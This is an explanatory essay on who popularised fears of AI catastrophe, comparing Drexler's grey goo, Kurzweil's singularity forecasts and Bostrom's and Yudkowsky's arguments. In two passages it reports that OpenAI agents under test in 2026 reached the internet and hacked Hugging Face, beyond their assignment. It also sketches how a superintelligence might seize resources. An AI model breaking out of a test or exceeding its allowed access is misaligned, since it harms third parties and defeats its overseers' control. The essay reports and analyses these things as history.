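# Who popularised the idea of AI catastrophe: Kurzweil, Drexler, Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared

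## The four writers and what it means to popularise an idea

In an AI catastrophe, artificial intelligence causes the death of most or all people, or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. The idea is now common enough that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic acknowledged in its stock prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Four writers usually share the credit for bringing this idea, or ideas close to it, to wide audiences: the engineer Eric Drexler, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. None of them invented the idea of dangerous machines, which appears in writing from Samuel Butler in 1863 to Vernor Vinge in 1993, so the question is who spread it.

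### The writers

K. Eric Drexler, born in 1955, took three degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ending in 1991 with a doctorate on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines and materials atom by atom. In his popular book *Engines of Creation*, published in 1986, he coined the phrase "grey goo" for a scenario in which tiny self-copying machines consume the living world. He later turned to AI, and in 2019 he wrote a long report on it for Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Drexler's *About the Author* gives his present post as Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, where he works on the geopolitics of advanced AI. According to *Eric Drexler*, a profile page at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), he still does research and advisory work on nanotechnology as well as AI.

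Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, studied computer science and literature at MIT and became known as an inventor, notably for a reading machine for blind people in 1976. His best-known books are *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He has worked at Google since 2012. In 2024 he repeated two old forecasts, that AI would reach human level by 2029 and that people would merge with machines by 2045. *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (Fortune, November 2026) collects six people's views, including his.

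Nick Bostrom, born in 1973, is a Swedish philosopher who also trained in physics and computational neuroscience. He earned his doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. His main book on AI is *Superintelligence* (2014). He is now principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded.

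Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, attended neither high school nor college. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first aimed to build a safe superhuman AI and only later warned against building one. He published most of his writing free online, including several hundred essays and a Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking. In 2009 he started LessWrong, which became the main site of the rationalist community, the readers and groups that formed around those essays. His first book on AI with a large commercial publisher, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, came out in 2025. He remains a research fellow at MIRI.

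| Year | Drexler | Kurzweil | Bostrom | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | *Engines of Creation*; co-founds the Foresight Institute | | | |
| 1990 | | *The Age of Intelligent Machines* | | |
| 1992 | *Nanosystems* | | | |
| 1999 | | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | | |
| 2000–2002 | | | Doctorate (2000); paper defining existential risk (2002) | Founds the Singularity Institute (2000); *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) |
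| 2005–2006 | | *The Singularity Is Near* (2005); co-founds the Singularity Summit (2006) | Founds the Future of Humanity Institute (2005) | Begins essays on the blog Overcoming Bias (2006) |
| 2008–2009 | | Co-founds Singularity University (2008) | Co-edits *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) | Two chapters in Bostrom's collection (2008); founds LessWrong (2009) |
| 2012–2013 | *Radical Abundance* (2013) | *How to Create a Mind*; joins Google (2012) | | |
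| 2014–2015 | | | *Superintelligence* (2014) | *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015) |
| 2019 | *Reframing Superintelligence* | | | |
| 2023 | | | | Article in *Time* calling for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs |
| 2024 | | *The Singularity Is Nearer* | *Deep Utopia*; his Oxford institute closes | |
| 2025 | | | | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| 2026 | RAND Europe | Google | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | MIRI |

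The four writers' careers overlapped. The ecologist Pueyo (2018) records in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit under the auspices of Yudkowsky's institute. Bostrom's institute sponsored the blog on which Yudkowsky wrote his early essays, and later gave Drexler a fellowship. Two or three of them may therefore share credit for a single success.

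### The terms

Bostrom defined *existential risk* in 2002 as a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's potential. The second half of that definition includes futures where people survive but never again decide anything important.

Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. His definition does not specify how it would be built.

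The term *intelligence explosion* refers to an argument as well as an event. The statistician I. J. Good put the argument forward in 1965. He argued that if a machine surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

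The *singularity* is a predicted point at which machine-driven change becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow. People use the word loosely. Vinge tied it to the arrival of superhuman intelligence and thought it might end in human extinction, while Kurzweil gave it a date and looked forward to it. By November 2026, some Silicon Valley leaders were saying that it had already come (Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*).

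*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky's earlier term, "friendly AI", was more demanding and meant an AI that is good for humanity at large. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, allows for both senses, describing an aligned system as one that acts on the values of a particular person, an institution, or humanity as a whole. The difference matters. Pueyo considers a thought experiment in which AI perfectly serves the growth of competing firms, and concludes that most people might not benefit, or even survive.

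A person can hold some of these beliefs without the others. Kurzweil expects superhuman AI and expects it to go well. Whether he popularised the idea of AI catastrophe therefore depends on how much credit he gets for persuading people that superhuman AI is coming. He arguably deserves some, since people don't fear a machine they think is impossible, but his books could also leave a reader more optimistic about AI. Drexler's claim is doubtful for a different reason, which is that his most famous disaster scenario involves nanomachines rather than AI.

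### Four roles and four audiences

"Popularise" covers several jobs, which different people may do. One is originating the argument. Another is bringing it to a mass audience, which takes a good title and good examples more than new ideas. A third is making the idea respectable enough for a professor or minister to repeat without embarrassment. A fourth is organising people around it through institutes, conferences, websites and salaries.

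Success at one job can even make another harder. Burden et al. recount that in *Our Final Century* (2003) the astronomer Martin Rees, who took catastrophic risks very seriously, placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Kurzweil's wide readership had not made him respectable to Rees. Yet in 2012 Rees co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose main topic, according to Pueyo, is the dangers of AI. Book sales do not explain what changed between 2003 and 2012.

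The audiences also need to be considered separately. The general public is the largest, and polls and sales figures provide some evidence about it. Company founders and funders are few, and the best evidence about them is what they say and fund. AI researchers leave citations, surveys and career histories, while officials leave speeches and laws. A small audience can matter a great deal. When Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial in 2015, most of it went to 37 projects around the world, according to Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Persuading him may have done more for the field than persuading a hundred thousand readers with no money to give.

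We therefore have to distinguish reach from influence. Reach is how many people came across a writer's work or name, and influence is how much people's beliefs or actions would have differed without that writer.

### Who already gets the credit

Several authors have already said who popularised the idea, mostly in passing and in works about something else. Jan Leike, who later led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the most specific account in the last chapter of his 2016 doctoral thesis on the mathematics of learning agents. He names Yudkowsky, after Vinge, as one of the key people to popularise the dangers of AI, and writes that Bostrom "gave the topic credibility" with *Superintelligence*. He credits both with helping to bring the worry into the mainstream media, but considers Bostrom's efforts more important. Kurzweil appears in the chapter only in a string of citations, and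 Drexler does not appear at all.

Leike was well placed to know how young researchers came to the subject, but he was not neutral. In his acknowledgements, he thanks Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes for travel support, and four fellow students for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, go further and write that AI safety "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". Their data cannot show where the ideas began, because they mapped who wrote papers with whom at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. If anything, the data limit how much of the research the claim covers. Of the 6,442 papers on safety or ethics that they kept, 2,959 belong purely to AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased systems. They trace that field to critical theory, applied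 ethics and the social study of science.

Burden et al. also centre their account of the 2000s on Yudkowsky and Bostrom. They give Kurzweil some credit as one of the earlier speculators who brought ideas about AI risk into "the public's subconscious". Pueyo divides the credit differently, tracing the framing of the debate, in which the first superintelligence turns out either friendly or hostile, to Yudkowsky's work of 2001. He says that Kurzweil "popularized" a transhumanist view of superintelligence, which welcomes technology as a way to radically alter the human condition, and that Bostrom wrote what is widely regarded as the reference book.

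Pueyo's chronology also has entries for three famous men who were not among the four. The physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues published an article in April 2014 that, in Pueyo's words, "attracted much attention to this issue". In October of that year Musk said that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, and in January 2015 Bill Gates said he was concerned. People who first heard of the danger from a headline in those months very likely saw one of these three men named in it.

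Much of this disagreement arises because the sources address different questions. Roytburg and Miller discuss the idea's origins, Leike mostly discusses its credibility, and Pueyo, when discussing Kurzweil, is concerned with how it reached a mass audience. Leike and Pueyo do disagree about who brought the idea into the mainstream media. Leike puts Bostrom first, while Pueyo's dates suggest that Hawking deserves much of the credit.

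### Three tests

None of these authors checks a claim of influence against evidence. Three questions make a start on it:

1. Did attention rise after the work appeared?
2. Had the people who changed their minds met the work, or heard its argument from someone who had?
3. Would they have changed their minds anyway?

*Superintelligence* makes a fair trial run. It came out in July 2014. Musk's statement, Gates's statement, an open letter from AI experts on keeping AI beneficial, and Musk's $10 million all followed by the end of January 2015. So far, so good for Bostrom. But Hawking's article had appeared three months *before* the book, which means that attention was already rising and that the book cannot have caused the article. (Bostrom's earlier papers might have helped; the dates alone cannot settle that.)

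The book does better on exposure. Burden et al. report that both Gates and Musk praised it. But Gates said in January 2015 that he agreed with "Elon Musk and some others", so he may have encountered the argument through more than one source.

The third question is the hardest because we can't observe what would have happened after 2014 without the book. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI, had taken off in 2012, and its results were alarming some people independently of any philosopher's arguments. Burden et al. name the book and the deep learning boom together as the "rallying cry" that drew talent and money, and say only that the book's publicity "may have contributed". Indirect evidence can help a little, such as whether similar people who never encountered the work reached the same view, or whether someone else was about to publish the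 same argument. Researchers can also ask people what influenced them, though memory is unreliable and naming a serious book is more flattering than naming a film.

This test gets harder to pass over time. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. We hardly need a book to explain why someone began to worry about AI that summer. But an earlier writer may be part of the reason that person saw the news as a warning about AI getting out of control rather than as an ordinary security failure.

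## The case for Drexler: self-copying machines and an early popular warning

The case for putting Drexler first rests largely on timing, since he published *Engines of Creation* in 1986, twenty-eight years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He worked out from physics and chemistry what a machine that nobody had built might do, and told general readers that it could destroy life on Earth. Novelists had already described similar dangers. In Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964), swarms of tiny robots dominate a planet, and in Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), engineered cells absorb much of the living world. But Drexler was writing nonfiction, and he gave a design and numbers that readers could check.

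Drexler also had some scientific standing. He traces his work on molecular engineering to a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote the book's foreword. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler recalled that Minsky had also chaired his doctoral committee.

### Assemblers and the doubling example

The central machine in the book is the assembler, a device smaller than a living cell that builds things by putting atoms, or small groups of atoms, in place. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's description, in which an assembler looks like a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a tape and turns its instructions into arm movements and changes of tool. Conveyors bring in molecules, some for energy and some as building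 material. The arm moves each piece into position, and a chemical reaction bonds it to the growing structure.

If the tape holds instructions for building another assembler, another tape reader and another tape, the machine can copy itself. Drexler called such a machine a replicator. He estimated that it would need fewer than 150 million atoms, about 100 million of them in a simple computer, then assumed a billion for a wide margin. At a million atoms per second, roughly the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is close to the time a bacterium needs to reproduce under good conditions.

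Each copy then starts making copies, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, or 36 doublings, and 2 to the power of 36 is 68,719,476,736, so Drexler's figure of "over 68 billion" is right. He added that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day, outweigh the Earth in less than two days, and exceed the mass of the Sun and planets four hours after that.

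These claims roughly check out too. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. Starting from there, a ton takes about 18 hours, the mass of the Earth about 38 hours and the mass of the Sun a little over 43. (Getting from the Earth's mass to the Sun's takes five hours rather than four, but he had left himself plenty of slack in the two days.)

However, Drexler imagined his replicator in a bottle of chemicals, and added that the bottle would run dry long before any of this happened. The example shows how fast replicators can multiply by doubling, and that they stop when the materials run out.

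The catastrophe comes seven chapters later, in "Engines of Destruction", where the replicators feed on the living world instead of chemicals in a bottle. Drexler imagined artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than solar cells, crowding out real ones, and tough artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The phrase "grey goo" appears in only two paragraphs and a note. Drexler used it to argue that machines that outcompeted all life might be superior in an evolutionary sense and still be worth less than a species of crabgrass.

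### AI in *Engines of Creation*

The book also has a chapter on AI, called "Thinking Machines", which people who remember the goo often forget. Drexler distinguished social AI, which could pass for a person in conversation, from technical AI, which could do engineering. He expected technical AI to greatly speed up invention, because automated engineers could design new machines, including better computers for AI, far faster than people could. He also warned of a political danger in "Engines of Destruction", arguing that states have always needed people as workers, and that once machines did the work, a totalitarian state might simply get rid of its people. This comes close to AI catastrophe as defined here, though a government does the killing.

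At least some of this reached people with no special interest in the subject. Richard Mansfield, editorial director of the home-computer magazine Compute!, told readers in his *Editor's Notes* (1987) that molecular engineering and AI would together produce a "Genie Machine". He listed artificial thinking "far deeper and faster than the human mind can fathom" among the dangers, and worried that replicators would make human muscle and mind irrelevant.

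Mansfield repeated the doubling example but left out the bottle. In his version the machines build their offspring from air or mud, and after a couple of days they outweigh the solar system. He mentioned one of Drexler's safeguards, a counter that would shut replicators off after a set number of generations, and said the second half of the book was about containment. Still, one year after the book's publication, he had made an example about the limits of growth read much more like a forecast.

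### The public career of grey goo

Magazines did much to spread Drexler's ideas early on. *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction, ran a feature in November 1986, and Drexler credits it with popularising the terms "nanotechnology" and "grey goo". Moravec (1986), a well-known roboticist, reviewed Drexler's book for *Technology Review*. *Whole Earth Review* printed a critique by Garfinkel (1990), a rebuttal by Drexler and a further reply from each. Platt (1993) wrote *Nanotech: Engines of Hyperbole?* for *Wired*, a feature about Drexler and his colleague Ralph Merkle as they designed a robot arm of about four million atoms.

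Much of the coverage focused on the technology's promise. A feature in The Independent, *The Age of Miracles?*, called Drexler "Mr Nanotechnology" and described him as a minor celebrity in Japan, where television shows and magazines took up his vision and a minister was putting more than $200 million into a nanotechnology centre. This is good evidence that Drexler's ideas reached a wide audience, but much weaker evidence that he frightened anyone.

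Fear of self-replicating machines grew after the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about them in *Wired* in 2000. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. In University of Toronto Magazine's summary of the plot, swarms of tiny flying robots evolve, infect people and cause them to melt. This differs from the grey goo Drexler described, whose replicators could be dangerous without targeting people.

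Prince Charles then asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to consider the "enormous environmental and social risks" of nanotechnology. Newspapers reported that he feared grey goo, though he later wrote that he had never used the phrase. The society published its report on 29 July 2004 and concluded that self-replicating machines were too far in the future to concern regulators.

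From 2001 to 2003, Drexler and Richard Smalley argued in articles and open letters about whether anyone could build an assembler. Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. He objected that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space. He also argued that they would be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off.

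Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) assemble molecules reliably without them, so some form of molecular assembly must be possible. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make many of the materials Drexler had in mind. Each man accused the other of damaging public support for the field. If Smalley was right, grey goo was impossible, along with Drexler's medical robots and almost free manufacturing.

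Smalley nevertheless helped spread the image he wanted to dispel. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* quotes him asking what would stop the robots before "everything on earth becomes an undifferentiated mass of grey goo".

Probably few people took any of this in. A survey commissioned for the Royal Society's report found that only 29% of British adults had heard of nanotechnology, even after the novel and the headlines about the prince. YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2024) asked 1,113 US adults about a range of inventions and found that 65% had heard nothing about nanorobotics, compared with 4% for AI. Among those who had heard of nanorobotics, 55% thought its widespread use would be good for society and 11% thought it would be bad. The equivalent figures for AI were 33% and 37%.

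Those answers imply that only about 4% of all adults surveyed had heard of nanorobotics and expected harm from it. In the same survey, 48% were very or somewhat concerned about computers more intelligent than people attacking humanity. Neither survey mentioned grey goo by name, and YouGov's came two decades after the scare peaked, so it could only measure whatever fear remained. But it is hard to argue from these numbers that Drexler taught the general public to fear replicators, let alone AI.

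### Why the scare faded

Drexler himself helped to end the scare. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that a factory can make things atom by atom without self-copying machines, and that such a factory would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering needed for a runaway replicator. The journal's publisher, the Institute of Physics, titled its press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), while the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, used *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004).

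Drexler retreated less than those titles suggest. In his 2004 article *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he gave up the accident scenario but maintained that physical law does not forbid runaway replication. He called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" from the chief danger, which was what people would deliberately do with powerful technology amid economic and military rivalry. A paper showing that nobody needs a replicator does not rule out someone building one as a weapon.

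In the same article, he explained that he had written about disaster because he feared the public would be so taken with the benefits, such as cures for cancer, that they would ignore the risks. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave the risks out. But he would have picked a less catchy name, and suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He would also have started with desktop factories, which are less alarming.

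Drexler went further in *No gooey nonsense* (2008), a comment on a journal article. He described the grey goo scenarios as popular fantasies that had grown out of "a few quite different statements" in his first book, which were obsolete by 1992 anyway. He seems too generous to himself here. Popular versions did add accidents and swarms that he had not described, but the passage about reducing the biosphere to dust is his, and Freitas and Merkle, who are sympathetic to his programme, cite it as the first warning of the danger.

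The Foresight Institute concedes in *Part I* of its account of the technology that Drexler's picture of destruction kept many scientists from taking his proposal seriously. They did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. People were also starting to use the word "nanotechnology" for research on new materials, electronics and medicine that had little to do with assemblers, as a profile in The Economist (2004) noted. Nobody built an assembler, so readers who were worried in 1986 had no new reason to worry in 2004, whereas people who worried about AI after 2014 could see the technology improving.

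### Drexler's later views on AI

Drexler returned to AI at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the report he wrote for Bostrom's institute. His slides from a workshop in Puerto Rico that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), set out the argument. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, or provide services. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can automate it, and the resulting tools speed up further development. Eventually AI can supply almost any service people want, including the development of new services.

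He calls the result comprehensive AI services and thinks it already amounts to general intelligence, so nobody has to build a single machine that can do everything. He therefore accepts a version of Good's intelligence explosion in which the improvement happens across a whole system of tools and developers, where people can guide it, rather than inside one machine that rewrites itself.

Drexler differs here from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose best-known argument combines two ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Together, these ideas suggest that a superintelligence with a harmless-sounding goal might still take what people need to live.

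Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis against that conclusion. If great intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve a small, bounded one that seizing the world's resources would not help achieve. Many intelligent systems are also not goal-seeking agents in the relevant sense. In his *Book Review* of the report, Scott Alexander gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which might handle hundreds of languages and complicated puns but would still be a translation app, with no desire to take over the world or even to get better at translating.

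In a chapter on the remaining risks, Drexler warned that AI services could empower bad actors, disrupt societies and produce addictive products. They could also help someone build the kind of dangerous agent that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear. He claimed that such an agent offers no compelling value, since services can do the same work.

That claim looks like the weak point. An economy may not need an agent that makes money by any available means, but the agent's owner might find it very valuable. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler over several months, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the ideas were important but he was sceptical about many of the conclusions.

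Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can do many different tasks, then became the centre of AI. In a retrospective on *Reframing Superintelligence* written four years after the report, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted reality "quite well", although the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. Companies do sell AI mostly as services, which supports his view. But they also build agents, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 were only supposed to be taking part in a test. Drexler can reply that his model always allowed for agents as one product among many. That defends the model but makes it less reassuring, since those agents went beyond their limited assignment.

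Drexler's recent writing is more hopeful still. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which was online by January 2026, draws together twenty-seven of his articles from two years. In it he writes that "intelligence is a resource, not an entity". He argues that people can direct superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own ends. He expects the resulting abundance to weaken states' motives for conflict, and better verification to help them trust agreements. He advises working backwards from good outcomes to the steps that lead there, whereas Yudkowsky wants to stop the technology.

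Few people seem to be reading this work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has admired Drexler for more than a decade, wrote *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* partly because he thinks Drexler can be "tricky or frustrating". One reader who commented on the guide found a recent Drexler essay "pretty seriously unreadable" and complained of vague metaphors that explained nothing. One comment proves little, but the fact that an admirer saw a need for a guide also suggests that this work isn't popular.

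### Did he popularise AI risk at all?

One objection to Drexler is that his famous disaster, grey goo, involves no AI. His book's chapter on AI does little to answer this, because the public discussion of *Prey*, Prince Charles and the Royal Society was about tiny machines. Grey goo does its damage by consuming things, without deceiving or outwitting anyone.

Drexler's defenders can reply that he supplied the pattern of argument. A review of the book by Foresight International, *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, sets it out well. The benefits of technology and the pressure of competition drive people forward, and the chance of a fatal error grows as they speed up. Since nobody can slow the pace, people must get better at foresight. If a machine could multiply its own power faster than anyone can respond, they would have to prepare before it existed. This reasoning, applied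 to self-improving AI instead of replicators, is a large part of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky later argued. The remark about crabgrass also resembles the orthogonality thesis, because both separate a thing's power from its worth.

I. J. Good had described runaway self-improvement twenty-one years before Drexler, and the mathematician John von Neumann had worked on self-replicating machines before that. Drexler added a call to prepare in advance, supported it with engineering detail and addressed it to a general audience. He therefore has a fair claim to have popularised a way of thinking about future technology. His claim to have popularised the idea of AI catastrophe is much weaker, and a similarity between two arguments does not prove that anyone learned one from the other.

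Drexler's machines still appear in arguments about AI, but as a secondary point. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects that a population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two.

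## The case for Kurzweil: making superhuman AI a familiar expectation

Unlike Drexler, Kurzweil put AI at the centre of his popular books. The case for him is that he persuaded more people than anyone else to expect superhuman machines, and to expect them by a particular year. Good and Vinge had predicted such machines before him, and the roboticist Hans Moravec was predicting them at the same time. But Kurzweil plotted the prediction on a graph, read dates off it, and has repeated two of them for more than twenty years.

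### From price curves to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that people usually assume technology will keep changing at the pace they are used to. He thinks the pace rises, because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. A faster computer helps them design a still faster one, and success attracts more money, which speeds up progress further.

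His main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine he worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, after inflation, and he plotted the results on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The line bent upwards because computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing. Moore's law, the observation that engineers fit twice as many transistors on a chip every two years or so, covers only the last part of the graph. Earlier computers used electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes and then separate transistors, and each time one technology neared its limits, another replaced it. Kurzweil therefore expected the exponential growth to continue with a new technology after Moore's law ended, which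 he thought would happen by 2019.

He is good at making this vivid. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he recalled sharing an IBM 7094 as a student at MIT. It took up half a building and cost tens of millions of dollars. He said the computer in a mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful. Together, those changes give a billion times more computation per dollar, or about thirty doublings. He had been a student in the late 1960s, so those doublings took about forty years, or one every sixteen months. He then predicted another billionfold gain in the next 25 years, which would need a doubling every ten months.

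Kurzweil then compared the curve with a brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. By the time of his 2005 book he had halved the estimate and moved the date to 2020. These numbers are rough, but even a large error in them moves the date by only a few years. If a brain does a hundred times more calculations than he thought, seven more yearly doublings make up the difference. A critic who wants to move the date by half a century therefore has to dispute the curve rather than the estimate of the brain's capacity.

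Kurzweil accepted that fast hardware alone wouldn't make a computer intelligent. He expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain. In a set of questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, he said that brain scanners were doubling in resolution roughly every year and that scientists would have working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He allowed a few more years to turn those models into software, and bet that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that people couldn't tell it from a human.

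The second date takes more arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a research group's analysis of the book, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world by then spends $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000. Each year's new machines therefore add 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as much as all living human brains together.
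3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶. A year's new machines now add a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
4. Kurzweil counts this as a profound enough change to call the singularity, and sets the date at 2045.

AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a billion. Machines that matched the whole human race in the early 2030s would surely be disruptive already. The third step, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, also requires another thirty doublings, which must come every five or six months to finish by the mid-2040s. At one doubling a year, the singularity would slip to the early 2060s, so the 2045 date depends on the growth rate itself continuing to rise. AI Impacts also noted that Kurzweil's software argument shows that knowledge of the brain is growing fast, but not that it will be enough in time.

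AI has advanced mostly by another route, since nobody built today's language models by scanning a brain. Kurzweil partly anticipated this in the 2001 essay, where he also suggested training massive neural networks to understand language and then having them read all the world's books and magazines, which is roughly what AI companies later did. In any case, readers can remember 2029 and 2045 without following his reasoning.

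### Books, a magazine cover and talks

Kurzweil's three best-known books all sold well, though it is hard to say how well. A publisher's blurb on AbeBooks calls *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) a national bestseller. Publisher's pages call *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) a New York Times bestseller and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) an "instant" New York Times bestseller. None of these descriptions gives a list position or sales figure, and "bestseller" can mean anything from a week near the bottom of a list to a year at the top. The New York Times' *The most blogged-about books* (2005), based on a survey of 5,000 widely read blogs, ranked *The Singularity Is Near* thirteenth, with *Freakonomics* first.

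His media career probably peaked with the *Time* cover of 21 February 2011, headlined "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The cover story, Lev Grossman's *2045* (2011), described Kurzweil's 1965 appearance on a television game show, his 39 patents and 19 honorary doctorates, and his ideas about the singularity. The Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology* quotes Grossman as calling the singularity "not a fringe idea" and "a serious hypothesis". Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* joked that any topic on the cover of stodgy *Time* must be either mainstream or past its best.

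He also wrote for magazines and often spoke to theatre audiences, industry conferences and Congress. In *Merging of mind and machine*, an article for Scientific American, he wrote that it had taken ninety years for $1,000 to buy a machine that could run a million instructions per second, and that the industry now added that much every day. A documentary about him, *Transcendent Man*, came out in 2009.

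Kurzweil's forecasts, some dating from 1999, still get international press coverage. In June 2026 Hopewell, in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, reported Kurzweil's view that ageing could stop being a one-way process within about a decade. In September itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported in Hungarian that he was standing by his forecast for 2029 and thought merging with AI could multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. In November a Croatian newspaper published a translation of a Popular Mechanics piece by Orf, *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (2026), or "Humans will reach the singularity within 19 years".

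Publishers and friends claim more for Kurzweil than this. The publisher of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) credits its predecessor with having "spawned a worldwide movement", and on the book's website Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says that few people have done as much to shape how the world thinks about AI. Both statements are advertising, so a sceptic's view is better evidence. The economist John Quiggin reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and reread his review in October 2026. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he says he thinks superhuman AI is still twenty years away, but that Kurzweil's book previewed nearly all the claims people have been making lately. He also credits Vinge with popularising the singularity first, in the 1980s and 1990s.

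### What Kurzweil wrote about danger

Kurzweil did warn people, sometimes bluntly. He wrote in the 2001 essay that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion that they could pull the plug. But a few paragraphs later he predicted that superhuman intelligences would look to ordinary humans like "transcendent servants", able to meet every human need with a trivial part of their powers.

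Kurzweil expects engineers to base superhuman AI on the human brain and people to merge with it, so that civilisation remains human. If he is right, the problem Bostrom and Yudkowsky focus on, a separate machine with its own goals, hardly arises.

Chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near* covers the promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By robotics, Kurzweil mainly means human-level AI. The danger he describes in most detail in the accompanying questions and answers is that a terrorist could engineer a virus that spreads easily, kills reliably and takes a long time to show symptoms. He says far more people know how to do this than know how to build an atomic bomb. He called this an existential threat that was "already here", and told Congress that the country needed a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to respond quickly to new viruses.

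The list of dangers also included AI. MIT Libraries (2011) wrote in a short description of the book that the singularity might let people live indefinitely and might also produce AI "unfriendly to humankind", so people could learn of the warning without reading the book.

### Bill Joy's essay

The best evidence that Kurzweil frightened anyone is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), the cover story of *Wired* in April 2000. Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, dated "the onset of my unease" to the day he met Kurzweil.

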